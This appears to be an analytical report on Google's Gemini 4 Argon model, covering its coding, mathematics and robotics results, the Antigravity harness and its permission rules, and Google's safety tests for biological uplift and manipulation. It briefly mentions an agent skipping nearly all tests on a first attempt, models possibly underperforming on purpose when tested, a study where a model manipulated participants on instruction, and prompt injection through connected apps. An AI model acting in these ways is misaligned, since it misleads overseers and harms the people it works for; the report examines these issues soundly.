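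Other companies' models have also produced large speedups in Rust code. Before Google announced Argon, Woolf (2026), in *Writing Rust code that's faster than state-of-the-art libraries*, reported using a succession of them to make Rust code between 2 and 20 times as fast. Woolf published the prompts and measurements, and found that the agents needed suitable constraints to achieve these speedups. The results make it plausible that another leading model could have done the libgav1 work, but they don't show that one would have done it better, because the programs were different.

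### Freeing memory and optimizing quantum computing

Google's engineers have also used Argon agents to look for wasted memory in profiling data, which records how programs use memory across Google's data centers. Riley reported that this had freed more than 300 tebibytes (a tebibyte is about 1.1 trillion bytes) by the end of September.

The saving is worth a good deal of money: 300 tebibytes is the memory of 600 servers with 512 gibibytes each. But it could easily be a tiny share of Google's total memory. For a company with a million such servers, it would be about 0.06%.

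Memory savings are fairly easy to measure, because engineers can compare a program's memory use before and after a change. They also need to check that the program hasn't slowed down, since programs often keep data in memory to avoid fetching or computing it again. A large total may come from a few simple fixes to programs that run on very many machines. Those fixes would still be valuable, but the total would reflect the size of Google's data centers more than the difficulty of the work. Knowing the number of fixes, and how many of the agents' suggestions engineers rejected, would help readers judge how difficult the work was.

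Google has also reported a quantum computing optimization that was 40% better than a public baseline. The value of that result depends on what improved and how good the baseline was. Cutting the number of operations in a quantum calculation by 40% could matter a lot, since each operation can introduce an error, but the gain would mean much less if the baseline was a simple example that nobody had tried hard to optimize.

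### The mathematics papers

The mathematics is the most impressive of Google's case evidence, but the least informative about Argon. On 25 November, Google Research posted six papers, 274 pages in total, on the code-sharing site GitHub. 杨 (2026) reported in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* that a system of agents called Cogentic had produced all six from the original problem statements, without help from human mathematicians. Cogentic ran on "Gemini 4", but Google had released four Gemini 4 models by then, so the label could mean any of them or an internal version.

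Two of the papers are about factoring, the problem of finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a large number. The best practical method, the number field sieve, is fast in practice, but mathematicians had never fully proved its speed. Cogentic found a method that uses random choices and has a proven running time of the same general form:

exp(c · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3))

Here N is the number to factor and c is a constant. The previous proven bound for methods of this kind dated from 1992. The second paper gives the first method without random choices that is proven to run in less than exponential time.

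Neither result threatens encryption. 杨 gives the constant c as 105 for the first method, against about 1.92 for the practical sieve. For a 2,048-bit number, a common size in cryptography, the formula gives roughly 10^35 steps for the sieve and 10^1,900 for the new method. Trying every possible divisor up to the square root would take about 10^308 steps. The new method advances what mathematicians can prove about very large numbers, but nobody would use it on a computer.

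A third paper is about two-player games. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Finding an exact equilibrium can take an enormous amount of computation, so researchers look for fast methods that come close. When payoffs run from 0 to 1, the best guaranteed error for a fast method without random choices had been above 1/3, and Cogentic reduced it to 1/5. The other three papers improve bounds in cryptography theory, communication between computers, and graph theory. The improvement on the communication problem is very small, but it gets past a limit that had held for more than a decade.

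A bigger result followed a week later. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture*, reported that Google DeepMind and the mathematician Carlo Pagano had posted two papers on 2 and 3 December. The longer one proves a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which concerns number systems where a number can break down into primes in more than one way. If √−5 is added to the whole numbers, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of those factors breaks down further.

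Mathematicians measure how badly such a system fails with an object called its class group. The conjecture predicts how often certain patterns turn up in these groups. Davenport and Heilbronn proved the corresponding result for the prime number 3 in 1971. The new paper proves it for 5, showing that the relevant part of the group has an average size of exactly 2 across all the systems made with square roots of negative numbers.

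新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) identified the model as an unreleased internal version of Gemini 4, running in Cogentic and a second agent system, Aletheia2. Cogentic also wrote the main theorems of both papers in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and they passed the check. The proof is strong evidence of what Google's best system can do in mathematics but weak evidence of what Argon can do, because Argon's customers can't use that model and the agent systems may also have contributed a great deal.

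A reader still can't work out a success rate from Google's six papers, because they don't give the number of problems its agents tried. It could be six or 600. OpenAI's large mathematics release in October is more useful here. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that OpenAI's model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems, or 9%. OpenAI counted 63% of those 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of all the problems it tried. An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%, so the choice of problems clearly makes a large difference.

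### Robots

Google released its robotics demonstrations on 13 October. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) also reported that Argon scored 87%, the highest of any frontier model, on ERQA, a test of reasoning about objects and space. ERQA asks questions about images, so it can test whether a model knows which way a robot's gripper should turn, which is a skill robots need, but not whether the model can turn the gripper.

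In one demonstration Google reports, Argon controlled Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot with an arm. The task was to pick up two soda cans and drop them into a pedal-operated trash bin. Argon built a simulated copy of the bin and practiced standing on three legs before the robot stepped on the real pedal. In another demonstration, Argon used a robot arm to set a fallen mug upright and put a napkin inside.

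People had prepared a lot in advance, as the published prompts show. They told Argon where the cans were, gave it ready-made skills for Spot, and instructed it to use two other agents to check the positions of the robot's foot and hand. For the mug, the harness drew a two-centimeter grid on the camera image and supplied commands such as "grasp" and "place until contact". Argon chose the commands and coordinates, and other software moved the motors. Rao calls this "zero-shot" control, meaning that Argon had no training examples of the task, though it had detailed instructions.

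In a third demonstration, Argon directed a pair of hands in a video generated by Gemini Omni, another Google model, instead of a physical robot. Argon wrote instructions for Omni until the hands had arranged five letter tiles to spell "ARGON", which took 33 steps. This tests whether Argon can correct its instructions after seeing the result, but the video followed the laws of physics only as well as Omni could imitate them.

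All of these videos show successes. A robot that puts a can in the bin nine times out of ten can produce the same video as one that does it once in ten. For anyone who wants to control a robot with Argon, the success rate over repeated attempts matters more than the 87% on ERQA.

### What employees told Bloomberg

On 30 September, the day Google announced Argon, Bloomberg reported that some of the company's employees were less impressed with it. The Star reprinted the article, by Julia Love and Davey Alba, as *Google grapples with employee scepticism about new Gemini 4* (2026). People with direct knowledge of the work told Bloomberg that the model did well on benchmarks but less well when employees used it for real jobs, and that it struggled with some coding tasks. According to 华尔街见闻's summary, one of them singled out front-end design, which determines how an app or website looks and responds.

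Two people familiar with the model thought Google had tuned it too closely to benchmarks. Speaking about the industry in general, Surge AI founder Edwin Chen compared high benchmark scores to a child's good SAT results, which don't guarantee success in the real world. Surge AI publishes its own benchmarks, and Argon ranks first on some of them.

Google replied that it was inaccurate to say Gemini 4 performed poorly in areas such as coding. As evidence, it referred Bloomberg to Kavukcuoglu's remarks at a conference the week before, where he said he was encouraged by the model's performance, had the greatest confidence in the team, and was certain that Google was at the frontier. These remarks express the confidence of the person in charge of the model, but don't address front-end design or any other specific complaint. *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon,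 2026) also covers the dispute.

An employee familiar with the model's development denied to Bloomberg that it did badly on messy real-world coding. The employee said that Google had tested the model rigorously and that there was broad agreement inside the company that it was at the frontier. According to 凤凰网科技, some other employees thought Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were improving faster, while others thought the version about to be released had caught up. Some of the complaints may therefore have been about earlier versions.

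A few critics among thousands of users can't show how common a problem is, and neither can Google's success stories. Some employees were unhappy with the company's AI tools well before Argon. 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* described staff mocking those tools in June, and one employee said the jokes became more frequent when Jetski, Google's internal coding tool, broke down. People who use Argon through a bad tool may blame the model for the tool's faults.

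The anonymous criticism of Argon's coding is nevertheless more credible than anonymous complaints usually are, because test results support it. In Google's own table, Argon was more than ten points behind GPT-6 Astra on long software projects, and it came sixth on Google's test of Android programming. One critic also praised Argon, telling Bloomberg that it was strong at extracting information from video and competitive in security.

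The ADK run suggests that both sides could be describing the same model. An engineer looking at the two accepted changes would see that the agent had found and fixed real problems overnight, while one who had to review the other four might reasonably have complained that it struggled with real work.

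## How Argon works in developer tools and Search

Google's customers could use Argon without programming, through products that supplied the tools and instructions. Each product determines what the model can do by itself and when a person has to step in. Google's own products increasingly share one harness. Sequoia Capital's *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*, an interview with the head of Google AI Studio, describes Antigravity as the harness that connects Search, the Gemini app, Google Cloud and AI Studio. A fault in Antigravity could therefore affect several products, whichever model they run.

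### Antigravity 2.0

Antigravity is also the name of Google's coding product. The Next Web's *Antigravity turns into a full agentic development platform* describes version 2.0 as a desktop app, a command-line version and a kit for building agents. Ultra subscribers could select Argon in Antigravity from 13 October. Pro subscribers began getting it two days later, according to Schoon's *Gemini 4 Argon is now rolling out to Google's Antigravity* (2026).

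Users pick a model from a menu under the prompt box. If they change models during a job, the agent finishes its steps for the current instruction before switching, according to Google's *Models*, which documents an earlier version. Someone who switches to Argon halfway through may therefore mistake the previous model's work for Argon's.

#### One task, from instruction to review

Suppose a developer selects Argon and asks it to fix a booking form that accepts dates in the past. The harness gives Argon the instruction and access to the project's files. Argon reads the code behind the form and writes a plan, perhaps to check the date both in the customer's browser and on the server.

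The plan is what Google calls an Artifact, a piece of output meant for a person to inspect. Real Python's *Google Antigravity* lists code changes, screenshots and browser recordings as other examples, all easier to read than the agent's raw log. The developer can comment on the plan, as in a shared document. When Google introduced Antigravity in 2025, it said the agent would incorporate these comments without stopping work. Argon may therefore already be editing files while the developer is still reading the plan, so a comment corrects the work rather than approving it in advance.

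Argon then edits the code and sends the harness commands to run, such as the project's tests. *Google Antigravity* (2026), a technical guide on a personal website, describes the rules that control whether the harness runs them. Users write these rules, which match patterns in a command and either block it ("deny"), require a person's approval ("ask"), or let it run ("allow"). If several rules match, "deny" takes priority over "ask", and "ask" over "allow".

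For example, a developer might allow all commands for Git, the usual tool for tracking changes to code, so that Argon can save its changes locally without asking. A second rule could require approval for "git push", which sends changes to a shared copy, and a third could deny "git push --force", which can overwrite colleagues' work.

Pattern rules can miss a forbidden command inside a script with a harmless name. Antigravity also has a sandbox, which limits what a running command can reach on the computer. The guide rates these controls among the best on the market but notes that they restrict dangerous tools without removing them. Developers who build their own agents with Google's kit can leave a tool out. An agent with no function for deleting a website's address records can't delete them, even if someone tricks it into trying.

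After the edit, Argon runs the tests, opens the form in a browser and enters yesterday's date. The harness returns the results, and if the form still accepts the date, Argon tries again. How many mistakes Argon catches this way depends on the project. Varun Mohan, who leads Antigravity, said in an interview republished in Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* that an agent is only as reliable as the feedback it gets, and that agents can't correct themselves effectively if the tests take 45 minutes to run.

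The tests may also miss the problem. If the server is in London, the new check might accept a date that has already passed for a customer in Auckland. Every test could pass, and the browser recording would show the form correctly rejecting yesterday's date.

Finally, the developer reads the code changes and decides whether to accept them. In Google's overnight run on its own Python framework, reviewers rejected four of Argon's six proposals.

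#### Larger jobs and usage limits

In November Google added ways to delegate larger jobs. The /swarm command splits a job among several agents, which work in separate copies of the project so that their edits don't conflict. Verifier agents run tests and challenge the changes. Remote Agents run on Google's servers, so a developer can close the laptop and return to a finished proposal. With these features, people don't have to watch the agents as often, but someone still has to review the result. Verifiers may miss the agents' mistakes if both run on the same model.

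On 2 December Google announced that developers could approve routine steps by voice, though high-impact actions would still need a click. By then Argon was no longer on Antigravity's menu.

Quotas limit how much an agent can do. In rules that predate Argon, Google (2025) gave Pro and Ultra subscribers quotas that refresh every five hours and tied usage to the "work done" by the agent, so complex jobs use up more. On its Ultra benefits page, Google promises five or 20 times the Pro quota, depending on the plan. If a hard job took 30% of a Pro quota, a Pro subscriber could finish three before having to wait, and a subscriber with five times the quota could finish 16. Developers rarely know in advance how much work a job will take, so it's difficult to plan around the limit.

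### GitHub Copilot and GitLab Duo

Argon also runs in coding products from other companies. GitHub (2026) added it to Copilot, its AI coding assistant, on 13 October for customers on the Pro+, Max, Business and Enterprise plans. They could use it in several code editors, the command-line version (Copilot CLI) and Copilot's coding agent. GitHub bills usage at Google's list price.

Administrators of Business and Enterprise accounts can block Argon, but GitHub turns new models on automatically unless an administrator has changed the default. A company's developers could therefore start sending code to Argon without anyone there deciding to allow it.

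GitLab, a rival platform for storing and building software, offers agents through its Duo Agent Platform. GitLab describes agents for planning, security and data analysis, as well as "flows" that turn an issue (a written request for a change) into a merge request (a proposed change that awaits review). A flow can therefore do the work unaided but leaves a person to accept or reject the change.

Individual developers have less say over the model in GitLab than in Antigravity. According to GitLab's January announcement, as republished by Simply Wall St, the owner of a top-level group chooses the model and its subgroups inherit that choice. Administrators can restrict which users have access to the agents. Each user gets a monthly allowance of credits, and customers can buy more when it runs out.

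These descriptions all predate Argon, and GitLab's help text from early 2026 names Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the platform's model. They describe the conditions a model works under in Duo but don't show how well Argon performs there.

### AI Mode in Search

AI Mode, which offered Argon to Pro and Ultra subscribers, can answer a question in conversation and can also build a page to suit it. Fortune (2025) reported that Gemini 3 created layouts with interactive elements as it answered. A question about mortgages, for instance, might produce a calculator. The Next Web reported that Google had used Antigravity to build this feature.

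When Argon builds a calculator in Search, it writes a small program, but users see only the finished page, without the plan, code changes and test recordings that Antigravity gives developers. For most questions, users have nothing to approve, so they have to check Argon's work by following its sources or redoing a calculation. This is a weaker check than a code review, and users could easily miss a mistake in a formula.

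### The Gemini app and its tasks mode

Pro and Ultra subscribers could also choose Argon in the Gemini app. According to Riley, Google said the model would answer "more directly with less hedging", repeat itself only when necessary, and give more frequent progress updates on long jobs. The Stochastic Parrot tried to check the claim about hedging with 20 prompts but did not rank any model on the results. Twenty prompts are too few to detect a modest difference. If two models hedged equally often, one of them would still come out ahead on at least 14 prompts about one time in nine by chance.

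Less hedging is an improvement only if the answers are right, because hedges warn readers about doubtful answers. Argon's low hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis' tests is somewhat reassuring, but those tests consisted of short factual questions, and people use the app for many other things.

The bigger change was the tasks mode, which arrived in the app the same day. Subscribers in supported countries can turn it on with one toggle, and Gemini can then use more than 40 connected apps while they are away. Riley's examples include ordering groceries through Instacart and booking a table through OpenTable. The connected apps also include Adobe and Shopify.

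Tasks like these need different safeguards from coding because a grocery order costs money as soon as it goes through, while a developer can discard a bad code change before anyone uses it. Riley does not mention whether Gemini asks for confirmation before it pays, so users would do well to check before they connect a shopping account. Every connected app also gives the agent more outside material to read, which increases its exposure to prompt injection (instructions hidden in that material).

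The Mac version of the app also includes Antigravity's coding tools, so users can move from a conversation to a coding session. For people who use the app mainly for everyday questions, TechRadar's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is incredibly smart* says in its headline that the model "might not affect you much".

### Endorsements and measurements

GitHub reported in its launch notice that in early testing, Argon solved more tasks than previous Gemini models on every coding benchmark, with the largest gains in Copilot CLI. It also praised Argon for checking its work thoroughly and testing unusual cases before finishing. GitHub did not name the benchmarks or give scores. It compared Argon only with older Gemini models, so the results don't help a Copilot customer choose between Argon and Claude. GitHub also sells access to Argon, so the notice is an endorsement rather than an independent trial.

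The claim about gains on the command line is plausible even though Argon trailed its rivals in terminal tests, because a model can improve a lot on a weak predecessor and still be behind. The praise for its checking fits less well with Google's overnight project, in which Argon skipped nearly all the tests on its first attempt.

On 27 October Google published eight examples of Argon's use in the Gemini app and Antigravity. HelenTech's *Google、Gemini 4 Argon の活用例 8 つを紹介* (2026) describes a 3D scene of a sunlit library that Argon drew with 5,000 lines of formulas, and executive slides made from more than 80,000 NASA records. In another example, Argon used subagents, 3D modeling software and an image generator to turn a photo of a desk into a racing game. The game is better evidence than a video because anyone can play it, but Google chose the examples.

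Google has published test results for one Antigravity feature running on Argon. Citation Checker looks up each reference in a scientific paper and flags those that seem wrong or invented. Google tested it on 969 references, 74 of them problematic, from 17 papers. GPTZero, a company that detects AI-written text, had flagged eight of the papers as problematic, and the other nine were published conference papers.

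The checker had a recall of 70.1%, the share of bad references it caught, and a precision of 90.2%, the share of its warnings that were correct. These percentages correspond to roughly the following numbers:

- Bad references caught: 0.701 × 74 = 52, so it missed 22
- Total warnings: 52 / 0.902 = 58
- False alarms: 58 − 52 = 6, out of 895 valid references

A clean report therefore doesn't mean a paper's references are sound. Warnings would also be less reliable on ordinary papers, because Google deliberately included papers with many bad references in its test. If 1% of references were bad, the checker would catch about seven bad ones in every 1,000 references and raise about six false alarms, so only slightly more than half of its warnings would be correct. The test measured Argon together with the databases it searched, and Google ran it itself.

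Good tools can also hide differences between models. EconoTimes' *Antigravity Quotas Reset* (2026) links to its earlier report on an Antigravity add-on that helps chemists identify molecules. With the add-on and internet access, the much cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash matched Argon and Carbon at 97% accuracy.

### What users complained about

Some of the most detailed complaints about Antigravity 2.0 date from before Argon. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reported negative feedback about bugs, poor design, and agents that used up Gemini quotas quickly. *Antigravity 2.0..... lackluster?*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes agents on Gemini 3.5 Flash getting stuck in loops when a job involved more than 100,000 tokens of source material. It attributes this to the model failing to divide the work among subagents and the platform managing the context window badly. A stronger model such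 as Argon might divide the work better, but fixing the context management would require a better harness.

In a Google forum thread active on 2 December, a user asked the company to fix "over-aggressive classifiers" on Argon, meaning automatic filters that block too much. Another user wanted Google to remove a 10-megabyte limit on files dragged or pasted into Antigravity 2.0.

Reports like these are useful because benchmarks rarely include such problems. A model can score well on DeepSWE and still be frustrating to use if a filter blocks a harmless story, a file won't attach, or the quota runs out halfway through a job. But the reports are a poor guide to how common these problems are, because people with a problem are more likely to post than people without one. The thread about filters had only two replies. Google and GitHub could measure reliability much better by using their records to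 check how often users accept an agent's changes and how often a job stops with an error.

### What replaced Argon

Argon was available in Antigravity for seven weeks. According to EconoTimes, Mohan announced on 1 December that Google had removed it and Gemini 3.8 Flash from the menu to simplify the choice and direct resources toward preferred models such as Neon. Google also made a one-time reset of everyone's usage limits that day.

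Releasebot's copy of a Google post from early December lists who can use the newer models.

| Product | Who could use Argon from October | Newer models in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | Ultra, then Pro; removed 1 December | Neon and Hydrogen for Pro and Ultra; Carbon for Ultra |
| Gemini app | Pro and Ultra | Hydrogen for everyone; Neon for Pro and Ultra; Carbon for Ultra |
| AI Mode in Search | Pro and Ultra | Hydrogen for everyone; Carbon for Ultra |

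Neon is the closest to a new default for coding. Mohan called it the "everyday workhorse", with Carbon for the hardest reasoning. Antigravity's new Orchestrator can switch between Carbon and Hydrogen within one job. Google reported that the Orchestrator came close to Carbon's success rate on Terminal-Bench 4.0 while finishing tasks 19% faster and using 24% less quota.

Pro subscribers may have worse access to models in Search than they did in October. They could use Argon in AI Mode then, but of the three newer models, Google lists only Hydrogen as available to them there. If GitHub accesses Argon through the Gemini API, Copilot users will also switch to Carbon automatically on 15 December.

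## Tests for weapons assistance and manipulation

Google tests its new flagship models for abilities that could help people cause severe harm. Argon's most serious result was in biology, where Google could not rule out that the model was capable enough to contribute to severe harm if it had no safeguards. Google released it with safeguards it considered adequate.

### How Google decides whether a model is dangerous

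The rules come from Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety*, Google has revised them several times since May 2024, and version 3.1, the latest when Argon came out, dates from 17 April 2026.

The Framework centers on thresholds called critical capability levels (CCLs). Without safeguards, a model at a CCL could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set a CCL, Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to such harm, then the smallest set of abilities the model would need.

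Version 3.1 added a lower threshold, the tracked capability level (TCL), for harm that is significant rather than severe. Only some risk areas have a TCL.

| Risk area | CCL | TCL |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber attacks | Yes | No |
| Harmful manipulation | Yes | No |
| AI research and misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers didn't intend) | Yes, for AI research | Yes, for stealth and awareness of its situation |

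An assessment starts with a threat model, which describes who might do harm, how they would do it, and what an AI model could add. Google's CBRN threat models for Gemini 3 Pro drew on published research, past cases, surveys of experts and the judgment of its staff. The company called the resulting estimates of harm highly uncertain because there have been few real attacks to learn from.

Google then runs what it calls early warning evaluations, which test for the abilities in the threat model. A low score is reassuring only if the tests drew out the model's full ability, so Google tries to supply the tools and extra computing power that a capable attacker might use, a practice called elicitation. A model could also recognize that it is being tested and do badly on purpose. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers that possibility separately in its CBRN assessment.

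For each CCL, Google also sets an alert threshold, meant to warn that a model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment. If a model crosses the threshold, Google looks more closely at how near it is to the CCL, with outside experts if needed. The usual response is to add safeguards, but if Google decides that the model is still far from the CCL, it may change the alert threshold instead. That is reasonable if the threshold was badly placed, but a threshold that Google can change after a model crosses it offers less protection than one that Google has to act on.

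#### Safety cases and the decision to release

Google can release a model that has reached a CCL if it judges that safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. It supports that judgment with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. For a model with dangerous knowledge of biology, Google might argue that the model refuses nearly all harmful requests, that the few people who get past its refusals gain little, and that the company would notice repeated attempts and close the accounts. It would need evidence for each claim. If testers found an easy way around the refusals, the argument would depend much more on the other two claims. If a model has reached only a TCL, Google assesses the remaining risk but doesn't need to make a safety case.

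The Framework doesn't quantify acceptable risk. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective, and says safeguards should be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation".

Google also considers what other companies have already released. If a rival's model is just as capable and has few safeguards, Google reasons that its own model adds little risk. This makes sense for a single release, since withholding a model does little good if an equivalent is freely available. However, several companies could each use this argument to justify weaker safeguards, and the total risk would rise even if each company was right that its own contribution was small.

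For weapons and other misuse, Google requires these safeguards only when people outside the company will use the model. It may skip the capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the responsible people at Google accept the risk.

### Why "cannot rule out" differs from "has reached"

The evidence from an assessment may show that a model is below the CCL or has reached it, or it may be too weak to settle the question. When the evidence is too weak, Google says it "cannot rule out" the CCL and applies safeguards as a precaution. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains that this decision includes a safety margin for the limits of Google's threat models and tests.

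Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose 20 testers each try to get a complete and correct answer to a dangerous question, and all of them fail. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%. If a 5% success rate would worry the experts, they couldn't clear the model on this evidence.

The tests may also become too easy. If every new model gets nearly full marks on a test, it can no longer show that any of them is safely below a threshold, and Google would need a harder test to do so.

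Google could not at first rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a reasoning model from August 2025, had reached the CBRN threshold, but after further analysis it concluded that the model had not. It could revise its verdict on Argon in the same way. The verdict also doesn't include a probability. Experts might give it to a model they thought had a 10% chance of having reached the threshold, or a 60% chance.

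The difference matters less to customers because Google applies safeguards in both cases. In July 2026, Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, told Axios that the company would not launch a model that was reaching a CCL without appropriate safeguards, and that none had reached one so far (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026). Three months later, Google could not rule out that Argon had reached one.

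### How Google tests for help with weapons

CBRN tests are meant to show whether a model gives someone more help than they could get without it. Researchers call this extra help "uplift". A model that explains how a disease spreads may only be repeating a textbook, so Google compares its answers with what people can find on the web.

Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro describes four kinds of evidence, starting with the cheapest.

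Multiple-choice questions test whether a model knows relevant science and can reason about it. Google shuffled the answer choices and asked each question several times to reduce the effects of luck and of any bias toward answers in a certain position. Gemini 3 Pro improved significantly on LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests, but not on a test of troubleshooting difficult virology procedures. Google says that the knowledge these questions test is necessary but not sufficient for causing harm. A low score is therefore stronger evidence that a model can't help someone cause harm than a high score is that it can.

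Low scores have become rare, though. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found in June 2025 that models already had near-perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of this kind, well above those of human experts. Google seems to have adjusted. Its CBRN results for Gemini 3 Pro began with multiple-choice tests, while the Argon report puts "additional static evaluations" after its assessments of the two thresholds.

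Open-ended questions require the model to explain something in its own words, sometimes over several turns. Experts check whether the answers are accurate, contain anything not already on the web, and are detailed enough to act on. Gemini 3 Pro's answers were mostly accurate, but they offered little new information and lacked the detail that a poorly or moderately resourced group would need.

In red-teaming, experts play the part of an attacker. Google's experts divide a scenario into stages, briefly summarize what someone could learn about each stage from the internet alone, and then try to get more than that from the model. Gemini 3 Pro gave minimal help beyond what was already online. In biology, chemistry and radiology, it mostly saved time by gathering public information. Its nuclear answers were generally accurate and practical enough to act on, but they too contained little that wasn't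 on the web.

The fourth kind of evidence comes from real laboratory work. Laboratory skills are hard to learn from text, so a correct answer may be of little use to someone who has never handled the equipment. Panoplia Laboratories, an outside group, tested this in a randomized trial. Some novices could use language models, including the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, while a control group had only the internet. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, coordinated the trial and paid part of the cost. Google considered the trial's preliminary results when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro.

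This is the best design of the four, because it measures what people can do rather than how good an answer looks. But it is slow, so its results usually describe a model that has already been replaced. It also needs many people to detect a small effect. If 1% of novices succeeded with the internet alone and 2% succeeded with a model, researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An ordinary trial would probably miss that doubling, which could matter greatly for a weapon that might kill thousands.

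Outside testers also examined a slightly earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. In chemistry and biology, they found that it could save time for people with technical training but gave others little help and sometimes made them do worse. They rated its potential for misuse in radiological and nuclear areas as moderate, the second-lowest of four grades.

### What Google found in Argon

In red-teaming of Argon, Google found measurable gains over both web search and earlier models in two biological scenarios. This was the main change from Gemini 3 Pro, and Google could not rule out that Argon had reached the CCL.

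Argon's gain over web search means that the model helped. Since it also did better than earlier models, some of that help was new. If Argon had only matched Gemini 3 Pro, releasing it would have added little to what people could already get from Google.

However, red-teaming measures the quality of the help, and a better answer is still far from a working weapon. The experts who judge the answers can spot errors and fill gaps, which a novice might not be able to do. The outside tests of Gemini 3 Pro suggest that this matters, because the benefits went mainly to people with training. An attacker also has to get through every stage of an attack, and good results in two scenarios don't mean that a model helps with all of them.

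Experienced groups may be the bigger worry. The CBRN threshold Google used for Gemini 3 Pro concerns attackers with low to medium resources, who have the most to learn from a model. Experienced groups would gain less, but they start much closer to success, so even modest help could be dangerous. Few studies have measured how much AI helps them.

Google was more confident about chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. It ruled out the TCLs for all three with reasonable confidence, which is a stronger claim than ruling out the CCLs because the TCL is the lower threshold.

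| | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Argon, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology: gains over web search in red-teaming | Minimal, mostly time saved | Measurable in two scenarios |
| Biology: verdict | CCL not reached | CCL not ruled out |
| Chemical, radiological and nuclear: verdict | CCL not reached | TCLs ruled out with reasonable confidence |

The verdict on Gemini 3 Pro covered all four kinds of weapon together, but for Argon, Google separated biology from the rest. This is an improvement, because readers could not have worked out from a combined verdict of "cannot rule out" where the problem was.

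#### Did the model change, or the standard?

A change in Google's verdict doesn't always reflect a change in its models. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think crossed the CBRN alert threshold in 2025, but a few months later the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not, even though it did notably better than Deep Think on a DNA cloning test and about as well on the virology test.

Google had changed the Framework in September 2025. Under version 3.0, it began to assess how much additional real-world harm it would expect, instead of focusing mainly on ability. Google said the new approach was better calibrated to real harm. That may well be right, since a model can be very good at biology without making an attack more likely. But the approach also relies more on estimates of harm, which Google calls highly uncertain.

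Argon's result is harder to explain by a change of standard. Google found gains over its earlier models in direct comparisons, and those gains do not depend on where it set the threshold. It also did not clear Argon after moving to an approach that had cleared Gemini 3 Pro. Together, these findings are fairly good evidence that Argon is more capable in biology, but weaker evidence that the extra ability would lead to more attacks.

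Google restricts customers' access to this ability. In the company's internal tests, Argon refused requests for help with biological weapons and blocked more CBRN prompts than earlier models did, according to the Italian technology site Punto Informatico (2026).

### Testing whether a model can manipulate people

Manipulation needs a different kind of test. Experts can't tell just by reading a message whether it would change someone's mind, so researchers have to try it on people.

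Google distinguishes two kinds of harm from manipulation. A process harm occurs when a model gets around a person's reasoning, for example by exploiting fear, even if nothing bad follows. An outcome harm is a harmful result, such as lost money, an injury or damage to an election. The Framework covers only outcome harms. Its manipulation CCL concerns models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in direct conversation, in ways that could lead to severe harm. Google DeepMind (2026) calls this CCL exploratory and says its manipulation research is the foundation for its tests of models such as Gemini 3 Pro.

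In Google's largest published study of manipulation, from March 2026, 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India talked with an AI model about public policy, finance or health. The model used manipulative tactics when the researchers told it to, and it could change what participants believed and did in the experiment. Because the researchers asked for manipulation, the results are better evidence of what a dishonest operator could do with the model than of how often it would manipulate someone in an ordinary conversation.

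Even a study this large can only roughly estimate the effect for a particular country and topic. If the researchers had divided the participants equally among the nine combinations of country and topic, and then between a manipulative model and a comparison group, each group would have had about 560 people. When around half of the people change their minds, the difference between two groups of that size has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so an effect of less than about 6 points could easily be due to chance. Pooling the countries and topics gives a more precise average but can hide a strong effect in one of them.

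#### The comparisons behind the verdict on Gemini 3 Pro

In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro was better at manipulating people than a baseline without generative AI. It was not significantly better than earlier models and stayed below the alert threshold. Google concluded that the model had not reached the CCL.

The baseline matters because people often change their minds when they read about a subject, whoever wrote the text. Suppose 30% of participants change their view after reading ordinary material and 40% do so after talking with a model. The model's effect is the difference of 10 percentage points. Researchers often report such a result as an odds ratio, which here would be about 1.6 (0.4/0.6 divided by 0.3/0.7). A reader could easily think this means that 60% more people changed their minds, when the increase is a third.

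Comparing each new model with the one before it shows whether the latest release has increased the risk, but it can miss a gradual rise. If four releases in a row were each 2 points more persuasive than the last, each increase might be too small to be statistically significant, yet the fourth model would be 8 points above where the series began. Comparing every release with the same baseline would reveal the trend.

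Google again assessed Argon against a critical capability level (CCL) for manipulation, and its October report also covers elicitation and independent outside testing in this area. The fairest way to compare Argon with Gemini 3 Pro is to measure their effects against the same baseline, on the same topics and with similar participants. If Google gave Argon better instructions for manipulating people than it gave Gemini 3 Pro, some of any increase in effect would come from the instructions.

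#### From an experiment to real harm

These studies can show cause and effect when researchers assign people to groups at random. If more of those who talked with the model then change their minds, the model is the likely reason. Observing how people behave online gives weaker evidence of cause, because those who choose to talk with a chatbot may differ from those who don't.

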